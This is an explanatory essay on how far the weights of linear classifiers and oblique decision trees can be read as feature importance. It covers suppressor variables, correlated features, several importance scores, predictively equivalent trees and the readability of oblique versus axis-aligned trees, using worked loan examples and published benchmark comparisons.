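Brain researchers have argued for over a decade about whether a large weight means an important feature. They often train a linear classifier to recognise a mental state from recordings, then look at which brain locations have the largest weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights might cut in the wrong place.

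In one published example, the means of two classes differ by 3 on one measurement channel and are equal on another, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal weight on the second channel is twice that on the first, even though the second channel is uninformative on its own. This is partly because the second channel varies much less. After both channels are standardised, its weight is still 43 per cent of the first channel's.

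Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each feature. For a single linear score, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each feature with the score. In the noise example, w = (1, −1) gives Σw = (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x_1 contains the signal. An analyst can do the same calculation for any oblique split, using the training cases that reach it.

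For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is always proportional to the difference between the class averages, because ΣΣ⁻¹d = d. The Learning Hyperplane Tree is unusual because its weights before the cut-off are the pattern of the optimal classifier, and Li and colleagues use that pattern as a filter. These weights are therefore better evidence of which features differ between the classes at a split than optimised weights are, but they usually separate the classes less well.

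Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. The class signal made up 10 per cent of the data, a distracting signal 60 per cent and random noise the rest. They measured how closely the weights of a logistic regression, another linear classifier, correlated with the true pattern of the class signal:

| Training method | Correlation of the weights with the true pattern |
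|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 0.65 |
| Penalty on the squares of the weights | 0.76 |

After conversion, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The simple covariance of each channel with the class did equally well. The penalties brought the weights closer to the truth, but all three methods still put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained only the distracting signal.

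This weakens the case for using sparsity to make splits interpretable. A sparsity penalty limits how many features a split uses, but the remaining features may still be there to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues point out that a filter can extract a signal present in many channels with few non-zero weights, or a signal present in only one channel with many.

Later work largely supports them but disputes one claim. They had considered it safe to interpret the weights of models that work in the other direction, predicting brain activity from features of the task. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) objects that a feature in such a model can also have a large weight without containing any information about the response. In support of their main argument, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*,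 derived exact results for two features, one of them a suppressor, whose noise has an adjustable correlation c. Unless c is zero, the optimal weights and permutation importance both assign importance to the suppressor, but the pattern does not.

In the formulas of Wilming and colleagues, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's is −c·s_1/s_2, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. After standardisation, this ratio is always smaller in magnitude than c, so with a correlation of 0.2, the suppressor's weight is less than a fifth the size of the informative feature's. A large standardised weight on an unrelated feature therefore requires strongly correlated noise in this two-feature model, although small corrections can add up when there are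 many features.

Patterns also have weaknesses. If a classifier extracts the signal poorly, the noise left in its score also appears in the pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute size of the pattern values, because penalties and correlations between sources can affect the signs. An auditor also needs the weights, since x_2 has a pattern value of zero but still changes decisions.

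### Features that carry the same information

When two features overlap, the data may not determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose the bank takes income from both a payslip and a tax return, and the two figures, I and I′, are always equal. The first loan split could then be I − 2D ≥ 20, 0.5I + 0.5I′ − 2D ≥ 20, or 3I − 2I′ − 2D ≥ 20. All three make the same decisions, but the weight on the payslip figure is 1, 0.5 and 3 respectively.

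Penalties on the weights narrow the choice. A penalty on their squares pushes the two weights toward equal shares, so each copy of income appears half as important as the single figure did. A penalty on their absolute values rules out the version with 3 and −2 but is the same for every division into two positive shares. If the two figures differ slightly, this penalty tends to keep whichever fits the training sample better and remove the other.

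Duplicating a feature affects mean-difference weights differently. In the earlier example with weights of 1 for income and −0.5 for debt, a second copy of income also gets a weight of 1, and the original weights do not change. Income now counts twice, so a thousand euros of debt offsets 250 euros of income instead of 500.

Exact copies are rare, but partial overlap also makes optimised weights unstable. For weights fitted by least squares, including those of linear discriminant analysis, overlap multiplies the sampling variance by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3, and a weight's standard error is 2.3 times what it would be without the overlap. Overlap does not inflate the variance of the difference between two class averages in this way, because that difference is calculated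 from one feature alone.

A weight of zero is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* notes that an informative brain location may get zero weight under a sparsity penalty if other locations are enough for the prediction. Axis-aligned trees have a similar problem. *ControlBurn* (2021) describes trees that are penalized for splitting on a feature they have not used before. These trees consistently use one feature from each correlated group, so the others look useless.

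Such a penalty at least encourages a tree to keep using the same feature. Hada and colleagues' penalty applies to the weights at every split and is no smaller for features the tree already uses, so one split may use income while another uses a close substitute, such as tax paid. Their penalty can also reduce all the weights at a split to zero, which makes the split redundant and shrinks the tree. In *NSOTree*, adding this kind of penalty directly made training unstable. The model instead uses soft-thresholding, which moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and removes those that reach zero.

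Standard test data may understate the problem of overlap between features. Setzu and Ruggieri (2023), in *Correlation and Unintended Biases on Univariate and Multivariate Decision Trees*, examined 57 benchmark datasets and found that in half of them the average correlation between features was 0.2 or less. They attribute this to the common practice of removing correlated features before analysis. Their oblique trees clearly beat axis-aligned ones on only four of the datasets. The average correlation was higher in those four (0.31, against 0.20 to 0.22 in the rest), but this is only suggestive because there are so few datasets and they vary so widely.

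Their experiment with artificial data is clearer. The class depended on whether x_2 was greater than x_1, so the ideal weights were always 1 and −1. When the class labels contained no errors, the advantage of a single oblique split over a single axis-aligned one grew with the correlation between the features. As that correlation rises, each feature alone predicts the class less accurately. Using x_2 alone gives the correct class 75 per cent of the time with no correlation, but only 57 per cent with a correlation of 0.9. Oblique splits were therefore most useful when their weights were the worst guide to how well each feature predicts the class alone.

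### Different weights for the same training cases

Even when features don't overlap, the training data do not fully determine the weights. The first loan split, I − 2D ≥ 20, separates Ada and Ben from Cleo. So does each of the rules I ≥ 45, D ≤ 12 and J ≤ 7, the last of which favours people who have spent less time in their jobs. If these three applicants were the only training cases, an algorithm that counted errors would score all four rules equally.

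More cases narrow the choice, but a hyperplane can almost always be tilted slightly without crossing any case. The range of possible tilts tends to grow further down the tree, where fewer cases remain but the number of features is the same. For this reason, Murthy and colleagues' system, OC1, by default uses only axis-aligned splits when there are fewer than twice as many cases as features at a split.

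OC1 also sets weights partly at random. If changing a weight makes the split neither better nor worse, the program accepts the change with a probability that falls each time this happens. By default, it uses 20 starting positions per split and tries up to five random shifts whenever it gets stuck, so it can produce many different trees from the same data. Murthy and colleagues consider this an advantage because several trees can vote on a classification, but it also means that the weights in any one tree are partly due to chance. In separate work on data from the Hubble Space Telescope, they selected 2 of 20 features before training and obtained simpler, more accurate trees than with all 20. Training on all 20 had evidently not given the other 18 weights small enough to neutralise them.

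There is little direct evidence on how much the weights of oblique trees vary from sample to sample. Murthy and colleagues trained 50 trees for each result in their main comparison, and Li and colleagues repeated their experiments at least ten times. Both report how much accuracy varied, but not how much the weights did.

The closest evidence comes from simulations by Haufe and colleagues, in which the weights of linear classifiers varied much more across datasets than the corresponding patterns did. However, each dataset had a different noise structure, so sampling was not the only cause. Haufe and colleagues add that recordings of the same person in the same session often yield considerably different weights but relatively stable patterns, though they give no figures.

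One can check whether an oblique tree's root split is stable by retraining the tree on random resamples of the data and comparing the standardised weights. Lower splits are harder to compare because a different root sends different cases to them. A change in their weights may then come from the new cases or from a different choice among equally good hyperplanes.

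## How split weights are combined into importance scores for a whole tree

The bank manager in the loan example wanted to know which features matter overall. An importance score gives each feature one number for a whole tree, or for a forest of trees that vote. To calculate it, an analyst has to decide how much each split counts and how to divide the credit for a split among its features. According to *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), no theory defines what an importance score should estimate, even for a linear model with plenty of data. The scores in use measure different things and can rank the same features differently.

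### Adding up the weights

Stepišnik and Kocev (2020), in *Oblique Predictive Clustering Trees*, add up the weights directly. At each split, they divide the weights by the sum of their absolute values, then multiply by the fraction of training cases that reached the split. With absolute values throughout, the importance of feature j is

imp_j = Σ_s (n_s/N) · |w_sj| / (|w_s1| + … + |w_sd|),

where the sum runs over all splits s, n_s is the number of training cases at split s, and N is the number in the whole training set. The score measures a feature's share of the weight in the tests that a typical training case goes through.

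The published formula has no absolute-value signs, but the score needs them. Multiplying a split by −1 and swapping its branches doesn't change any decisions, but it reverses the sign of the split's contributions to a signed total.

Suppose 60 per cent of applicants in the loan tree fail the first split, I − 2D ≥ 20, and go on to the second, I + 2J ≥ 80. Income has a third of the raw weight at each split, so its total is 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.53. Debt gets 2/3, or 0.67, and years in the job get 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.40. Dividing by the overall total of 1.6 gives shares of 0.33 for income, 0.42 for debt and 0.25 for years, so debt ranks first.

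Now suppose the analyst standardises the weights, using standard deviations of 20 for income, 5 for debt and 10 for years. The weights become 20 and −10 at the first split and 20 and 20 at the second. The shares are then 0.60 for income, 0.21 for debt and 0.19 for years, so standardising has changed the top feature without changing the tree.

Before training each split, Stepišnik and Kocev standardise the features using only the cases that reach that split. This choice also affects the ranking. If incomes had a standard deviation of only 10 among applicants who failed the first split, the shares would be 0.54, 0.21 and 0.25, and years would overtake debt.

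To test their score, they added random features to six datasets, doubling the number of features in each. None of the random features received a high score in their ensembles of oblique trees. The score can therefore screen out pure noise, at least in these datasets. But the test can't show whether the original features were ranked correctly, because their true importance was unknown. It also didn't include features that cancel noise in others, like the second sensor in the earlier example.

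Adding up weights makes little sense if their sizes are arbitrary. NeuroData's *Supervised Decision Trees* describes oblique trees whose training algorithm draws candidate splits at random, with every weight equal to 1, −1 or 0, and picks a good candidate. All the features in a split therefore have weights of the same size, however useful each one is. A useful feature can still stand out in a large forest, but only by appearing in more splits.

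### Weighting splits by how much impurity they remove

Another common score counts the fall in impurity, because the number of cases at a split doesn't measure how well the split separates them. For axis-aligned trees, *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) gives the standard calculation, which adds up the weighted falls in impurity at all splits on a feature. For a forest, these totals are averaged over the trees. The result measures how much of the sorting of the training cases happened at splits on that feature.

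At an oblique split, several features produce the fall together. *Learning ON Large Datasets Using Bit-String Trees* (2025) calls a direct calculation infeasible for its oblique classifier, GRAF, for this reason. NeuroData's *Oblique Random Forests* nevertheless describes an impurity score for oblique forests. Such a score needs a rule for dividing the credit, and one option is to divide it in proportion to the weights:

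imp_j = Σ_s (n_s/N) · Δ_s · |w_sj| / (|w_s1| + … + |w_sd|),

where Δ_s is the fall in impurity among the cases at split s. If Δ is 0.10 at the first loan split and 0.20 at the second, the splits count for 0.10 and 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The second split now counts for more than the first, although fewer applicants reach it.

| How the loan tree's weights are combined | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
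| Raw weights, by share of applicants | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Standardised weights, by share of applicants | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Raw weights, by fall in impurity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Standardised weights, by fall in impurity | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

With raw weights, debt ranks first by share of applicants, and years in the job ranks first by fall in impurity. With standardised weights, income ranks first by both measures, but the order of debt and years in the job depends on the measure.

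Dividing the credit by weight is also only a convention. In the example with two sensors, the split x_1 − x_2 ≥ 0 removes all the impurity. Standardised weights give x_1 53 per cent of the credit and x_2 47 per cent, even though a split on x_2 alone would remove no impurity in the population.

Impurity scores have faults in axis-aligned trees too. NeuroData warns that they come from the training data, so they may not show which features help with new cases. It also warns that they favour features with many distinct values. Such features offer more thresholds, so there are more chances to find a split that looks good by luck.

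With 20 training cases, ten in each class, the initial Gini impurity is 0.5. Splitting on a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the class reduces this by about 0.026 on average, by chance. An unrelated continuous feature can be split at up to 19 thresholds, and the algorithm picks the best, so the chance reduction tends to be larger. An oblique split can increase it further. With 19 continuous features, some hyperplane will almost always separate the 20 cases perfectly, whatever their classes, so the split would score the full 0.5 even if all 19 features were irrelevant. Measuring the fall in impurity on cases held back from training would reveal this error.

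### Counting statistically significant weights

A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the cases and lets each split choose from a random subset of the features. Menze, Kelm and colleagues, in *On Oblique Random Forests* (2011), build such forests from oblique trees, using a penalised linear regression to find the weights at each split. Jaeger, Welden and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated and interpretable oblique random survival forests*, describe how the importance score works. At every split, a significance test gives each feature a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the feature added nothing to the linear model there. The score is

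count_j = the number of splits in the forest at which feature j has p ≤ 0.01.

It therefore measures how often there was good evidence that a feature helped, not how much it helped. A split of 10,000 cases counts the same as a split of 30, although small effects are much easier to detect with 10,000. Overlap between features makes their separate weights less certain and tends to lower their counts.

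The method needs a forest because scores from a single small tree can barely vary. In the loan tree, income could score at most 2, and debt and years at most 1 each.

A feature that only corrects another can also receive a high count, because it improves the linear model. Menze and colleagues see this as an advantage. They say their forests can use variables that are "invisible" to one-feature splits, and they prefer their score to the impurity and permutation scores of ordinary forests.

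### Disturbing a feature and measuring the damage

Permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling, avoids having to divide the credit for each split:

perm_j = error with feature j shuffled − original error.

*Learning ON Large Datasets Using Bit-String Trees* uses this method for GRAF, with cases held back from each tree's training. The method measures how much the finished model's accuracy depends on each case having its own value of the feature.

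Ada, Ben and Cleo can serve as a test set, with the loan tree's decisions as the correct answers. Shuffling years in the job changes no decisions. Shuffling debt changes only Cleo's, because a debt of 10 from Ada or Ben raises her score at the first split to exactly 20. Cleo receives one of their debts in two thirds of shuffles, so the average error rate is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22. Shuffling income also gives 0.22, because either Ada's or Ben's income would get Cleo approved. Years in the job had about a fifth share by standardised weight, but its permutation importance for these three applicants is 0.

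Jaeger and colleagues suspect that shuffling one feature may not disturb a weighted sum enough. Their alternative, negation importance, reverses the sign of the feature's weight at every split:

neg_j = error with w_sj replaced by −w_sj at every split − original error.

The larger a feature's weight, the more likely the feature is to change predictions. The method uses no random shuffling, so it gives the same result each time for the same forest and test cases.

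Negating a weight has the same effect as negating the feature's value, because (−w_j)x_j = w_j(−x_j). If the feature's average is zero, this moves each case's value to the same distance on the other side of the average. The root-mean-square change in the score at one split is then twice the standardised weight, which is more than the √2 times that shuffling produces.

By the same identity, a forest altered by negation makes the predictions that the original would make for patients with the feature's sign reversed. Some of these patients are as impossible as those that shuffling can create, such as someone recorded as not having type 2 diabetes whose blood test shows that they do. This casts doubt on Jaeger and colleagues' claim that negation avoids impossible patients because it does not shuffle the variables.

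The effect of negating a weight also depends on where the feature's zero is. Reversing debt's weight at the first loan split gives I + 2D ≥ 20, which most applicants would pass. If the bank first subtracts the average debt of 12, the original split becomes I − 2(D − 12) ≥ 44. Reversing the weight then gives I + 2(D − 12) ≥ 44, or I + 2D ≥ 68. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 passes the first altered split and fails the second. Centring features before negating their weights is therefore sensible, since it at least stops the result from depending on an arbitrary zero.

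### Which score best finds the relevant features

Jaeger and colleagues tested several scores on simulated data in which they knew which variables were relevant. The task was to predict the time until an event, such as death, with observation ending before the event in about 45 per cent of cases. They created 15 variables of each of five types:

- irrelevant variables, which had no effect on the outcome;
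- main effects, which had a linear effect;
- non-linear effects;
- combination effects, which acted through a weighted sum of three variables;
- interaction effects, which acted by multiplying with another variable.

All variables had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so negation did not require choosing a zero point. The datasets had 500, 1,000 or 2,500 cases, and the maximum correlation between variables was 0, 0.15 or 0.3. Each effect had the same strength, and a rise of one standard deviation increased the relative risk by 64 per cent.

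The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a score ranks a relevant variable above an irrelevant one. Guessing would give 50. SHAP averages the absolute size of a feature's estimated contributions to individual predictions, and gain measures how much splits on a feature improve the model's fit. Both were calculated for boosted trees, a series of axis-aligned trees where each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

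| Score and model | All types | Main | Combination | Non-linear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, oblique forest | 75.9 | 91.0 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 57.8 |
| Significant weights, oblique forest | 73.9 | 88.9 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 57.4 |
| Permutation, oblique forest | 73.2 | 88.7 | 74.8 | 67.9 | 58.0 |
| SHAP, boosted trees | 69.6 | 85.0 | 70.7 | 66.1 | 54.6 |
| Permutation, axis-aligned forest | 67.7 | 83.2 | 68.2 | 61.8 | 56.9 |
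| Gain, boosted trees | 64.6 | 82.6 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 49.2 |

Negation did best overall and in 26 of the 36 combinations of effect type, sample size and correlation. On the same oblique forest, it beat counting significant weights by 2.0 points and permutation by 2.7. Permutation did 5.5 points better on the oblique forest than on the axis-aligned one, so changing the model made more difference than changing the score. The results for SHAP and gain are harder to interpret because both the score and the model differ.

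The researchers expected negation to do well partly because each weight already takes the other features at its split into account, which should help when features are correlated. The detailed results offer little support for this. For combination effects with 500 cases, negation ranked uncorrelated variables correctly 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for permutation. When correlations could reach 0.3, the figures were 64.8 and 62.5 per cent. With 2,500 cases, negation's accuracy still fell from 99.8 per cent without correlation to 69.9 per cent with correlations of up to 0.3.

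The experiment is good evidence for using negation to screen variables in an oblique survival forest. It is weaker evidence about the weights of a single tree, and it did not test the sums of weights or the impurity scores described above on oblique trees. It also defined a variable's relevance by its relation to the simulated outcome, not by whether the model used it.

### What one number per feature leaves out

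An importance score doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against an outcome. Suppose the second loan split were I + 2D ≥ 80, so that debt counted against an applicant at the first split and in favour at the second. Debt would have a third of the standardised weight at both splits and an overall share of 0.33, which doesn't show whether an applicant should have more debt or less. Adding up signed weights wouldn't solve this, because the two effects would partly cancel and debt would look less influential than it is.

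The scores also average over people whom the tree treats differently, so they depend on who applies. If more than two thirds of applicants failed the first split of the original tree, years in the job would rank above debt by standardised weight, even if the standard deviations stayed the same. The bank could therefore publish a different ranking next year without changing its lending rules.

Permutation and negation depend on the test cases in the same way. Both measure how much accuracy falls across the whole group, so a feature that determines the decision for a few people can have a score close to zero.

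### Equivalent trees with different scores

Two trees are predictively equivalent if they give the same prediction for every possible input. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) show that impurity scores can differ greatly between such trees, even when every split uses only one feature. In their example, the outcome is 1 only if two yes-or-no features, X_1 and X_2, are both 1. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

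The initial Gini impurity is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. If the tree tests X_1 first, the cases with X_1 = 0 are pure, and the other half have an impurity of 0.5. The average is 0.25, so the first split removes 0.125. Testing X_2 in the impure half removes the remaining 0.25, so X_2 scores twice as high as X_1. If the tree tests X_2 first, the scores are reversed, although both trees make the same predictions.

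The loan tree has the same problem. It approves anyone who passes either split, so the bank could test I + 2J ≥ 80 first and I − 2D ≥ 20 second without changing a decision. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants pass the test on income and years, leaving 70 per cent for the test on income and debt. With the same standard deviations as before, the shares by standardised weight change as follows:

| Order of the splits | Income | Debt | Years in job |
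|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt first | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Income and years first | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Debt and years swap places in the importance ranking depending on which of two conditions the bank checks first, even though meeting either one is enough for approval. Standardising the weights does not prevent this.

Equivalent trees are common. McTavish and colleagues listed all axis-aligned trees of up to three levels that came close to the best achievable result on four datasets. For COMPAS, which records whether people were arrested within two years of leaving prison, an average of 12,785 such trees produced only 2,135 distinct sets of predictions. For data on whether people would accept a coupon, 666 trees produced 55 distinct sets. An algorithm that returns one tree may therefore be choosing arbitrarily among several equivalent trees with different importance scores.

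Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, check whether two trees are equivalent without trying every input. They compare each path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different prediction. If some input can follow both paths, the trees are not equivalent. For axis-aligned trees, the running time grows only polynomially with tree size. Their program took under eight minutes on trees with 6,003 nodes.

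The method reportedly also works for some restricted kinds of oblique tree. If all the features are continuous, each pair of oblique paths gives a set of linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine whether any input satisfies them all. Whole-number and yes-or-no features can make this check much harder.

Permutation importance is the same for equivalent trees, given the same test cases and shuffles, because it uses only their predictions. McTavish and colleagues say the same of SHAP. Negation importance is also the same for equivalent trees, because reversing the weights is equivalent to changing the inputs of the original tree.

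Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove the result for a corrected version of SHAP. They object to the usual version because it can give no importance to a feature that is critical to a prediction and some importance to one that has no influence. The corrected version gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. It then adds the features in every order and averages how much each raises the value. Fixing Ada's income and debt guarantees her approval, and any set that guarantees it must include both, so they score 1/2 each and years in the job scores 0. These scores explain one decision, but an analyst can average them over many applicants.

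| Score | Same for all equivalent trees? | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | No | Units and how many cases reach each split |
| Fall in impurity | No | Training cases and the rule for dividing credit |
| Count of significant weights | No | Number of cases at each split |
| Permutation | Yes | Test cases and the measure of error |
| Negation | Yes | Test cases, the measure of error and the zero point |
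| Corrected SHAP | Yes | The values each feature can take |

For permutation and negation, the trees must agree on the altered inputs as well as on real ones. In the earlier example, a bank records the same income twice, as I and I′. The rules I − 2D ≥ 20 and 0.5I + 0.5I′ − 2D ≥ 20 agree for every real applicant, but shuffling I′ creates applicants whose two incomes differ. This can change decisions under the second rule but not the first, so the permutation importance of I′ is zero for the first rule and can be positive for the second.

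Averaging over many trees can distort even a score that depends only on predictions. The Rashomon Importance Distribution summarises importance over all near-optimal trees, using repeated resamples of the data. If several of those trees are equivalent, the same predictions count several times. McTavish and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which the outcome depended directly only on X_3, which depended on X_1 and X_2. Counting each set of equivalent trees once reduced the distance between estimated and true importance by 22 or 23 per cent for all three features. The remaining error was substantial, so duplicate trees caused only part of it.

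## Whether an oblique tree is easier to read than an axis-aligned one

Someone who wants more than one number per feature can read the tree itself. An oblique tree often needs fewer splits than an axis-aligned tree of the same accuracy, but each split is harder to read. A small oblique tree with a few weights per split can be easier to read than the axis-aligned tree it replaces. But many of the most accurate oblique trees contain thousands of weights, too many to work through by hand.

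### How to measure readability

Most researchers measure readability by counting parts of the tree. Size is the number of splits, though some papers count leaves instead. A tree with two-way splits always has one more leaf than splits. Depth is the number of splits on the longest decision path, which is the most a person has to check for one input. For an oblique tree, the number of non-zero weights also matters, both at each split and in total.

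The loan tree has two splits, a depth of 2 and four non-zero weights. Marton's axis-aligned credit tree has three splits, a depth of 3 and three weights, one per split. The two are about equally complex by these counts, but the loan tree takes more arithmetic. The decision for Cleo takes two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and two comparisons, while the decision for the 24-year-old in Marton's example takes three simple checks.

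Being able to trace a model's decisions, which *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* calls "simulability", is different from understanding the whole model. Depth limits the work needed for the first, while the second depends on the size of the whole tree. (Even a short path can include features that the decision does not depend on, so it is not always a sufficient reason.)

### What a diagonal boundary costs

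Take a square with sides of length 1, and suppose that the points with y ≥ x belong to one class and the rest to another. One oblique split, y − x ≥ 0, classifies every point correctly. An axis-aligned tree can cut the square into m columns of equal width and set a threshold on y in each. The best threshold is the height of the diagonal in the middle of the column. This leaves two small triangles per column on the wrong side. The two short sides of each triangle measure 1/(2m), so its area is 1/(8m²), and the share of the square that the tree gets wrong is

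m × 2 × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m).

An error of 1 per cent therefore takes 25 columns. The tree needs 24 splits on x to separate the columns and one split on y within each column, 49 in all. If the splits on x keep halving the remaining columns, no path has more than six splits. A person can then classify a point with five or six easy comparisons, but to understand the rule they have to recognise a diagonal line from 49 thresholds. Halving the error doubles the number of columns but adds only one comparison to the longest path, so depth alone is a poor measure of how hard the whole tree is to read.

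The number of splits an axis-aligned tree needs rises steeply with a third feature. Suppose the boundary in a cube is z = (x + y)/2. An axis-aligned tree can divide the base into an m-by-m grid and set a threshold on z above each cell, which gives an error of 1/(6m). Getting the error below 1 per cent this way takes a 17-by-17 grid, with 288 splits to separate the cells and 289 to set the thresholds. The total is 577 splits, compared with one oblique split with three weights.

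Oblique splits don't make a tree easier to read when the true boundary is parallel to the axes. Marton's credit tree represents its rule exactly with three thresholds. An oblique tree that weighted all three features at every split would need nine weights to make the same decisions.

### A large comparison that favours axis-aligned trees

Setzu and Ruggieri trained both kinds of tree on 90 per cent of the cases in each of 57 benchmark datasets and tested them on the rest. They used CART for the axis-aligned trees. For the oblique trees, they generated seven candidate splits at each node, six from linear methods and one from CART, and kept the one with the lowest impurity.

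| Average over 57 datasets | Axis-aligned | Oblique |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training cases (per cent) | 93.2 | 81.1 |
| Accuracy on test cases (per cent) | 84.4 | 72.0 |
| Size of tree (nodes) | 57 | 59 |
| Share of weights that are not zero (per cent) | one feature per split | 41 |

The axis-aligned trees did at least as well as the oblique trees on 49 datasets, including six apparent ties, and worse on eight. The oblique trees were no smaller on average, and their splits were much more complicated. If the node counts include leaves, an oblique tree of 59 nodes has 29 splits. With 13 features and 41 per cent of the weights non-zero, those splits would contain about 150 non-zero weights, while an axis-aligned tree of 57 nodes would have 28 thresholds.

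Something evidently went wrong in training the oblique trees, so these results can't settle the question against them. On the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the oblique tree was right for only 36.1 per cent of test cases. Since there are two classes, reversing all its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 63.9 per cent, and always guessing the more common class would have been right at least half the time. The oblique trees scored below 50 per cent on nine of the datasets.

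The oblique trees also did 12 points worse than CART on their training cases, which is especially odd because CART's own split was always among the candidates. Setzu and Ruggieri suggest that the oblique trees overfitted, meaning that they learned accidental details of the training cases, but an overfitted tree does well on those cases. The study, including its figures on tree size, is therefore weak evidence about well-trained oblique trees.

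Setzu and Ruggieri's results give a reason to expect modest gains from oblique trees on popular benchmarks. For every pair of features in each dataset, they compared a linear classifier using both features with classifiers using either one alone. Using both improved accuracy by at least 2 per cent in fewer than 16 per cent of pairs. They call this test a weak approximation, but it suggests that many of these datasets have few slanted boundaries. On their artificial data, which had a single straight boundary, the axis-aligned trees had up to 50 per cent more nodes than the oblique ones.

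### Comparisons that favour oblique trees

Mao and Cao (2024), in *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, trained oblique trees by gradient descent on 16 datasets with 4 to 40 features, where the task was to predict a number. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model predicts. At every depth they tested, their trees did better than CART on new cases:

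| Depth | Most splits possible | CART, R² (per cent) | Oblique tree, R² (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 46.5 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 58.6 | 77.9 |
| 8 | 255 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 67.2 | 72.0 |

An oblique tree with at most three splits did slightly better than a CART tree of depth 8. If every feature had a weight, the three splits would contain between 12 and 120 weights, depending on the dataset. At the lower end of that range, the oblique tree is clearly easier to read.

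The most accurate trees were much larger. When Mao and Cao chose the best depth for each dataset, their trees reached an average R² of 81.8 per cent, against 74.2 for CART and 81.9 for a random forest. They present the average depth of 6.6, compared with 10.1 for CART, as an advantage for interpretability. But these oblique trees had 476 splits on average, with about 7,100 weights and thresholds. The average depth does not reflect this because a few deep trees can contain most of the splits.

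Panda and colleagues also report large gains in classification. On the Balance Scale data, which has four features, their oblique tree of depth 2 classified 90.2 per cent of test cases correctly, while a CART tree of depth 4 reached 74.9 per cent. The oblique tree has at most 12 weights and the CART tree at most 15 thresholds, so the oblique tree is more accurate without being much harder to read. On MNIST, the oblique tree reached 96.2 per cent and CART 85.6 per cent. But an oblique tree of depth 8 can have 255 splits, each with 780 weights, one per pixel feature, which makes 198,900 weights.

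In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, an oblique tree had 32 leaves, while an axis-aligned method called VIPER reportedly needed more than 1,300 to perform comparably. With eight features, the oblique tree's 31 splits have at most 248 weights in total, so it is smaller even if each weight counts as much as an axis-aligned split.

Some of the reported gains in accuracy may come from comparing oblique trees with weak axis-aligned ones. On the Pendigits dataset of handwritten digits, Panda and colleagues report 97.0 per cent accuracy for their tree and 89.9 for CART, but they took the CART figure from an earlier paper. Good, Kovach and colleagues, in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* (2023), trained both kinds of tree themselves and got 97.6 per cent for oblique trees and 96.4 for axis-aligned ones. The gap was 7.1 points in the first paper and 1.2 in the second,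 though the two papers split the data differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

More accurate oblique trees are not always smaller. *Hinge Regression Tree* includes earlier results for CART and for oblique trees trained by alternating optimisation, which improves one split at a time. The errors below are typical prediction errors in each dataset's own units.

| Dataset | CART: leaves | Oblique: leaves | CART: error | Oblique: error |
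|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 12.8 | 58.6 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| CPUact | 57.2 | 52.7 | 3.28 | 2.71 |
| Ailerons | 15.0 | 60.2 | 2.85 | 1.76 |
| CTSlice | 700.0 | 74.8 | 2.69 | 1.54 |
| YearPred | 135.0 | 157.9 | 9.79 | 9.11 |
| Concrete | 113.0 | 192.0 | 7.22 | 7.17 |
| Airfoil | 479.8 | 147.1 | 2.75 | 3.13 |

The oblique trees had lower errors on six of the seven datasets but more leaves on four. On Abalone, they had more than four times as many leaves for a 7 per cent lower error, so anyone who wanted a readable model would probably choose CART. On CTSlice, the oblique tree had about a ninth of the leaves and a much lower error. But CTSlice has 384 features, so a single split could contain 384 weights.

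The paper's own trees are smaller still, averaging 5.8 leaves and a depth of 3 on the Concrete data, with an error of 6.92. Each leaf contains a linear formula instead of a fixed prediction. With eight features, the splits and leaves together hold about 95 numbers, compared with 225 for CART (112 thresholds and 113 leaf values). The whole oblique model is shorter to write down, but one prediction can take 32 multiplications, compared with about 11 comparisons for CART.

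### Setting weights to zero

The most direct way to simplify oblique splits is to remove features from them. In *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018) introduced alternating optimisation, an algorithm that starts from an existing tree and returns one that is no larger and makes no more classification errors. With a penalty on the weights, it produces the sparse oblique trees that Hada and colleagues later fitted to neural networks to study the networks.

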